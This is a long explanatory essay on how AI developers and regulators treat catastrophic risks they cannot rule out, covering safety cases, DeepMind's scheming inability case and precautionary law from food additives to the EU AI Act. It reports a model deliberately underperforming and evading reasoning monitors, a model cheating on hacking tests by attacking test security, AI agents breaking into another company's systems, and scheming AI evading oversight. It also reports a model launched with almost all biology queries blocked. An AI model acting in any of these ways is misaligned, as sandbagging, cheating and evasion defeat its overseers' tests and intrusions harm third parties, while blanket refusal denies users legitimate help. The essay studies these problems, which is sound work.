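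Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may show only that this training worked. A user who finds a way around it may get much more out of the model. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version without this training, as Anthropic did for many of its biological and chemical weapons tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions.

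People who use a model after its release may have better tools than its testers did. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's risks shift with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and with scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps). Tests done before release cannot include tools that have not yet been written.

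Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. It did so because they had told it to, and in OpenAI's alignment tests it kept to safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its monitors would have detected it.

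The same caution applies to tests of a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave Astra some very hard hacking tasks that it could cheat on by attacking the security systems around the test. Astra never tried to cheat, while its predecessor had tried in 56 percent of the tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The rule of three quantifies this uncertainty.

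### What a safety case contains

Because a single test proves so little, AI developers have borrowed the *safety case* from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as that a model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The *evidence* might be a set of test results. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would be that anyone who could carry out the attack could also do the test tasks, and the model cannot do them.

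A good safety case also lists the objections that could defeat it, called *defeaters*, such as the possibility that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) roughly follows this pattern in its section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first of its eight numbered claims is that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the first limitation it lists is that "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

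The method suits aircraft better than AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and know a lot about how its parts fail, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after training it. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the supplier changes it.

*Safety Cases* (2024) divides the arguments AI developers can make for a system's safety into four kinds. An *inability argument* is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A *control argument* is that the safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe. A *trustworthiness argument* is that the system could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A *deference argument* relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

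The inability argument is the simplest of these, and it usually goes as follows:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of the attacker, works out how users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not carry out those plans either.
3. The developer shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning that reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
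4. The developer shows that the red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

The last step is probably the hardest to support, because nobody can list the plans that the red team missed.

Success on a proxy task also means something different from success on the real task, because the proxy is usually easier. Being able to fry an egg, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for running a restaurant kitchen. When a model fails a proxy task, that is evidence that it can't do the real one, provided the elicitation was good. When it succeeds, the developer loses an argument for safety, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

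Tests have already failed to settle whether one AI model could significantly help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts average about 0.22, and it passed the mark Anthropic had set on two longer tasks. It did poorly on another test, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold for significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make and use such weapons. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, so a company may have no way to find out whether a model that does well on most of its proxy tests is dangerous.

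In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which hold that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and later ones to move away from them. If models keep improving, they will eventually have those abilities, and developers will then have to argue that nobody will use them to cause unacceptable harm. Mistakes will also do more harm by then.

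### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is very hard to show that a model has no such goals, so DeepMind argued instead that Gemini could not do severe harm while working inside the company, even if it had them.

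DeepMind reasoned that a scheming AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: *stealth*, the ability to get around human oversight as well as the most skilled people can, and basic *situational awareness*, some knowledge of what it is and of the setting it works in. A model that lacked either one would therefore be safe in this respect. DeepMind then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

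*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of this argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, but found problems with almost every part of the case.

Some of the problems were about scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it as a research exercise.

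The reviewers also doubted that an AI would need so much stealth. DeepMind had argued that it would, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers replied with two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

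Neither example quite fits, because both were accidents and Knight's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion figure. But if a careless change can get past ordinary controls and crash millions of computers, a deliberate change that looks careless might do the same. DeepMind's premise needs more support than a comparison with employees, especially since an AI can work faster than they can and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once.

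The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They thought any precise number would be too subjective, so they gave verdicts in words. They judged the results to be "moderate confirmation" that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in actual use. The situational awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The reviewers added that other safety-critical industries never rely on testing the product alone, but also examine the organisation that makes it and how it works.

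The reviewers also objected that the case had no expiry date. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind was working to build some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. The reviewers wanted a safety case to state how long it holds and what observation would invalidate it.

Most of their recommendations follow from these gaps. A developer should say what decision the case supports, define the harm, describe the model along with its tools and oversight, and name the parts of the argument it trusts least. Reviewers should work out how the system might do harm before they read the developer's list, so that they don't miss the same things the developer missed. They should also build *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. Trusted reviewers should have controlled access to evidence that has to stay confidential.

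The review did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to attack the case, and they held it to the standard for a release decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. The time they needed may be a harder problem to fix. Anthropic released new versions of its top model in June, September and November 2026, so a three-month review of one version could end after the next had come out.

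### "We could not rule out"

When tests are inconclusive, what happens next depends on the company's own policy. Anthropic's policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that a model needed those protections if it had reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a lack of evidence leads to more protection.

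When Anthropic was launching Claude Opus 4, it had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states, "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that includes software to block weapons-related answers and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic switched these protections on and released the model, adding that it might return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if further tests showed that those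 were enough.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It rated the product "High" for biological and chemical risk and released it with the safeguards that this rating requires. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for experts to review. It quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that a release without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI used almost the same wording about evidence and precaution for its next major model, GPT-5.

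The phrase came up again on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI wrote of Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". "Critical" is the rating above "High", and for cybersecurity it covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

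OpenAI did pause certain large training runs for two weeks that summer, but this followed an actual incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test.

In 2026, Anthropic's uncertainty moved to a higher threshold. The company now calls the threshold for help with known weapons CB-1. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

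The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with its help rated that help at a median of 2 out of 4, and none gave it the top score, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. They also found order-of-magnitude errors and few new ideas. In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, at least on that task. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 but applied the wider biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5.

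The weaker threshold, CB-1, is also unsettled. Sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses it, and said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. It described the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low "but still not negligible". After recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and it released the model.

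In all these decisions, "cannot rule out" led companies to add safeguards, and at most to a delay or a partial pause. A halt is possible in principle, because Anthropic's 2025 report describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A company that could not build such safeguards would have had to stop, but each company concluded that it could build them. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable's stronger safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users".

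### Precaution, or marking one's own homework?

There is a good case that this is precaution working as it should. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence. The companies acted on fairly weak evidence and chose a remedy that leaves most uses of the product unaffected, which is how Randall thinks precaution should scale. With Astra, the suspicion turned out to be correct within a month, so a company that had waited for proof would have acted late.

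The companies have also accepted false alarms. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 "with almost all biology queries blocked", including harmless questions from students and scientists, because a harmful project can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. A regulator that had banned the model would have found it harder to adjust after two months.

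The company that stands to earn money from a release also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house. It revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, a few weeks before judging that Mythos 5 did not reach it. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the danger better, and that may well be right, but manufacturers in other dangerous industries do not usually set the limits for their own products. Discussing a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "confidently ruling out" the danger was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A financial interest can do the most damage when judgements are subjective, even if the people making them are honest.

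A developer that relies on safeguards still has to prove a negative. It must show that nobody will get past the safeguards, rather than that the model is incapable. The evidence is again mostly a record of failed attempts. Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence" of a critical way around Fable 5.1's protections. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of tricky hacking requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. That still leaves about one in twelve for the other layers of protection to catch. Outsiders can check little of this. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's July 2025 release, argued that the company's standard for securing its models was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

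The companies deserve credit for acting before they had proof, but that does not make them the right judges of whether they have done enough. Outsiders check some of their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's on how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Such checks are still rare in the research behind these decisions. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person classified the papers. Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps in DeepMind's case with almost no help from the company, but they could do so only because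 DeepMind had chosen to publish its argument.

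## How do courts and regulators treat a risk that cannot be excluded?

AI companies have so far largely decided for themselves how to handle a danger they cannot rule out. Makers of food dyes, pesticides and aircraft answer to legislators, regulators and judges, who have dealt with such dangers for decades and have nearly always accepted some risk. The clearest exception is an American law on cancer-causing food additives.

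### A zero-risk law in practice

In the 1950s the FDA allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide and known carcinogen, in food. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, feared that other carcinogens would follow. "That door should be slammed shut and locked," he told his colleagues. The Ninth Circuit quoted him in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), one of two appeals court rulings on how strict the resulting law was.

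Congress passed the Delaney Clause in 1958 as part of a law on food additives. It bars regulators from treating an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals, whatever the dose or benefits. Congress added a nearly identical clause for dyes in 1960. At the time, scientists could not name a safe dose of any carcinogen, and the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, promised to ask Congress for more discretion once they could.

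The clause applies only once somebody has found that a substance causes cancer, so it never required anyone to prove that an additive carries no cancer risk. Tests can miss carcinogens. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true tumour rate at the dose they ate could be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three. Scientists feed the animals very high doses partly to make up for such small numbers. The law therefore set a zero-risk standard only for known carcinogens, which is why manufacturers could comply with it.

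The same wording became stricter in effect as science improved. The other appeals court ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), cites an industry count of four known human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 the count was 37, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces. According to Michigan State University's *Food & Ingredient Safety*, scientists looked for parts per thousand or per million in 1958 and can now look for parts per trillion.

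Better instruments mattered most for substances that get into food as traces. In 1962 Congress had made an exception for carcinogenic drugs given to farm animals, provided that inspectors found no residue in the meat. In 1995 the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked whether they could treat a very small residue as no residue. The Justice Department (1995) advised that they could not, even when the residue was below the level of significant risk. A drug could therefore become illegal when a better instrument detected its residue, even though the meat was no more dangerous than before.

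### Two dyes and four pesticides

American courts usually let agencies ignore a *de minimis* risk, one too small to justify regulation. Agencies can exempt whole categories of cases where regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", as the D.C. Circuit (2017) repeated in a case about pollution from farms.

In 1986 the FDA tried to make such an exception for two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists calculated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at worst one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye probably none.

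The D.C. Circuit agreed that these risks were trivial. For comparison, it cited an estimate that eating one peanut containing the legally permitted amount of a natural mould poison every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had chosen rigid wording and had rejected proposals to give the agency more discretion.

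The judges saw that the rule could make cosmetics more dangerous. A company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. But the judges thought Congress's choice was understandable because Americans were frightened of cancer, dyes had little value beyond appearance, and Congress could change the law if it turned out badly.

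The Delaney Clause applied to pesticide residues that became more concentrated when a crop was processed, while a different rule for raw crops let regulators weigh benefits against risks. A pesticide could be legal on a raw tomato but illegal in tomato paste. In 1988 the EPA tried to ignore lifetime cancer risks below one in a million, and kept four carcinogenic pesticides on the market on that basis. The Ninth Circuit struck this down, holding that Congress had meant to prohibit carcinogens "regardless of the degree of risk involved" and that only Congress could change the rule.

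The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn. William Reilly, who had run the EPA when it lost the case, had warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

Congress gave way in 1996. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, which estimated that the loss of pesticides would affect about 100 crops, approved the change by 45 votes to none. The new standard for pesticide residues, described in the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, is "a reasonable certainty of no harm". That may sound like zero risk in politer language, but the committee explained how it expected the EPA to turn the phrase into numbers:

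- If a pesticide is harmless below some dose, people's exposure should be at least 100 times lower than the dose at which animals show no effect.
- If no dose is known to be harmless, as with many carcinogens, the added lifetime risk should be no more than about one in a million.
- Where data on children are incomplete, the EPA should normally add another tenfold margin.

The law lets the EPA keep allowing some pesticides that exceed the cancer limit, within a further cap, if they protect consumers from a worse danger or if losing them would seriously disrupt the food supply. The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence, which at the time typically took five years and $8 million for a new pesticide.

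The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and cakes, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA explained that the dye causes cancer in rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available science did not support claims that it endangers people, but the clause required the agency to withdraw approval anyway. Food companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines have another year.

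Congress dropped the zero-risk standard where it threatened the food supply and kept it where it mostly threatened food colourings. This is defensible because banning a product with little value and good substitutes does little harm, even if the danger is imaginary, and spares the regulator a long argument about dose. The case for such a rule is much weaker when people would lose something important or when the substitute may be worse.

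### "Safe" is not "risk-free"

Most American safety laws have no Delaney Clause, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what one of these laws requires when no safe dose is known. The case concerned benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

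OSHA had not found that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless industry clearly proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. This policy shifted the burden of proof to industry and set a standard of proof that was nearly impossible to meet.

The Court struck down the new limit. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "'safe' is not the equivalent of 'risk-free'", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA therefore had to find that the existing one left workers with a *significant* risk, and Stevens put the burden on the agency to show that such a risk was more likely than not.

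He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Between those levels, the agency had to use its judgement. It did not need scientific certainty or an exact figure, and it did not have to wait for workers to die before acting. It could also make cautious assumptions where reputable scientists supported them.

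OSHA might have been able to meet this test. Industry witnesses had estimated, on the most cautious assumptions, that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about one in 2,000 per worker, much closer to the petrol example than to the water. But OSHA had refused to rely on such estimates. It later did its own risk assessment and in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. Until then, the legal limit was ten times higher.

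The ruling carries less authority than its fame suggests. Five of the nine justices voted against OSHA, but they did not agree on one opinion, and only three joined the passage on the burden of proof. Stevens was also interpreting only one statute, and he noted that some other laws on toxic substances required companies to prove that their products were safe. American law therefore has no general rule on who bears the burden of proof, which depends on what the legislature wrote in each statute.

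### More than conjecture

European law gives regulators more room to act early. In February 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how it would use the precautionary principle. The communication warns against aiming at zero risk, but most of it is about procedure. Regulators should first identify a possible harm, then have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow, and take precautionary measures only if the result is too uncertain to settle the matter. Any measure should be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks. Regulators should also consider the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as new evidence arrives.

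The communication also has no general rule on the burden of proof. Companies already have to show that products needing approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides, are safe. For other products, regulators may shift the burden to the company case by case.

A European court considered these ideas in 2002 in a case brought by the drug company Pfizer. Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer made, to animal feed to speed up growth. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, making related antibiotics useless in hospitals. The EU's own scientific committee thought there was no immediate risk to public health. EU governments withdrew the drug's approval anyway in December 1998, and Pfizer argued that they had applied a zero-risk test.

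The court agreed with Pfizer that a zero-risk test would be wrong, because nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future risk. Regulators may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", but they need not wait for conclusive proof. They may act if the risk is "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court found that the risk met this standard and upheld the withdrawal. It also held that regulators could disagree with their scientific committee, provided they gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

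Regulators had to justify their decision in both the benzene and the Pfizer cases, but the European court accepted weaker evidence. A regulator who has good scientific reasons for concern, but cannot show that a significant risk is more likely than not, would probably win under the Pfizer test and lose under Stevens's test in the benzene case. This difference matters for cases in which AI companies "could not rule out" a dangerous ability. When Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, it had some positive evidence, including clearly better scores on proxy tasks. A regulator with the same evidence could plausibly have met the European standard, but it is much less clear that it could have met the American one.

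International trade law makes a similar distinction. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require countries to base health measures on an assessment of the risk. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled against the EU. Science cannot provide absolute certainty that a substance will never do harm, but the tribunal held that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that those rules require countries to assess.

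But the tribunal did not require a risk to be large or to show up in a laboratory. It wanted governments to consider the danger in "the real world where people live and work and die", including the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones. A government may also follow a respected minority of scientists. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and one of those cases would come from hormone-treated meat. The tribunal gave this estimate little weight because of the evidence behind it, not because the risk was too small. Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat himself, and the EU had no other study that supported a ban on that specific ground.

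Later in 1998, in a dispute about Australian restrictions on imported salmon, the same tribunal added that a country may choose zero risk as its level of protection, but must first show that there is a real risk to protect against. Under trade law, a country therefore cannot justify a restriction by pointing out that science is never certain. The EU kept its hormone ban and put up with American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year.

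### Limits in numbers

None of these rulings settled how much risk is acceptable. Some regulators have answered with figures, and the British approach is among the most complete. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, developed it for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. It divides risks into three bands:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Treatment |
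|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

An employer has to reduce risks in the middle band as far as is "reasonably practicable", a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. This means reducing a risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safety barrier would halve the yearly risk of death for 100 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and would last 20 years. It would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over that time. In 2001 the regulator valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the barrier worth £100,000.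 The employer would have to buy it at that price, and probably at two or three times that price, but not at £10 million. If the case comes to court, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

The regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. In 2001, it suggested that the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if it is higher than about 1 in 5,000 per year.

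Numbers from different fields are hard to compare. The American pesticide limit of one in a million over a 70-year life works out to one in 70 million per year, which is 7,000 times stricter than the British limit for the public. But the pesticide limit covers only one chemical among many, and the British limit is the highest risk the regulator will tolerate. Companies must normally go well below it.

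Aviation regulators based their limit on past crashes. When they set it, a large airliner had a serious accident about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the plane's systems caused about a tenth of these. That made one system-caused accident per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided this rate equally among them. Each failure must therefore happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

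This partly supports what Ball told Tegmark about aircraft, but a manufacturer still has to argue that each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause one.

AI regulators cannot easily copy this method. The aviation figure starts from a known accident rate and a list of the ways a plane can fail. For an AI catastrophe, there is no known accident rate to divide among the possible failures, and one of the main worries is that any list of those failures would be incomplete.

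### What AI law requires

The AI laws passed so far contain no numerical limit on catastrophic risk. They mostly require companies to assess that risk, decide how much is acceptable and explain the decision.

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | If a danger cannot be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must reduce risks and judge the rest acceptable | Usually their own records, which authorities can inspect | Sale is allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable |
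| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks | The EU's AI Office | The Commission can demand safeguards, or a restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The AI Office | No release unless they judge the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The public and state officials | Release is allowed, with disclosure |
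| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | Much the same as in California |

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or exam marking, under conditions. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", and for most of these systems it lets the provider decide. National authorities can still order a company to fix or withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous, even if it complied with the rules. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August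 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand safeguards once an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". This threshold is close to the Pfizer test, which requires more than conjecture but less than proof. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

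The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code comes closest to specifying what happens when a company cannot rule out a danger. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers in advance for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. It must state which tiers it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, such as abilities that poor elicitation failed to reveal. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with that margin included. Its report to the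 AI Office must also describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had found that it lacked such a description.

The company therefore bears the burden of proof, and uncertainty counts against release. But the company also proposes the standard of proof. The AI Office can challenge a weak standard, though the Code sets no numerical threshold that the Office could cite.

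California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The word "foreseeable" excludes the purely theoretical dangers that the WTO tribunal set aside. Large developers must publish a framework for handling such risks, report their assessments when they release a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

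The law prohibits a company from releasing a model whose dangers it cannot exclude, or even one it considers dangerous, only if the company's own framework does. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, contained the same kind of prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law, which has no such prohibition. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The federal government may challenge both state laws, since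 President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### What companies have promised

These laws rely heavily on companies' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent.

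Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would accept, which is the area the law depends on most. Every company scored below 25 percent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could measure, and none published the probability or severity of the dangers it had identified. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, without making clear who could order one. Almost none committed to looking for kinds of danger not already on its list.

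These scores are best read with caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third. They compared a young industry with much older ones, and they graded written promises rather than what companies do. A company might run a careful safety programme but describe it badly, or describe a poor one well. They also scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Companies could still have scored higher, since a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

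The vagueness is a particular problem under a law like California's. If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, vague promises are legally safer for the company than precise ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose companies to liability, and note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. British employers cannot protect themselves by being vague, because the regulator sets the limits and the courts decide what was reasonably practicable.

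### Must states act already?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, whatever their own legislatures have passed. They reason that the precautionary principle has grown beyond environmental law into a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction. They also rely on the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this view, if AI threatens human extinction, a state that fails to regulate it breaches that duty.

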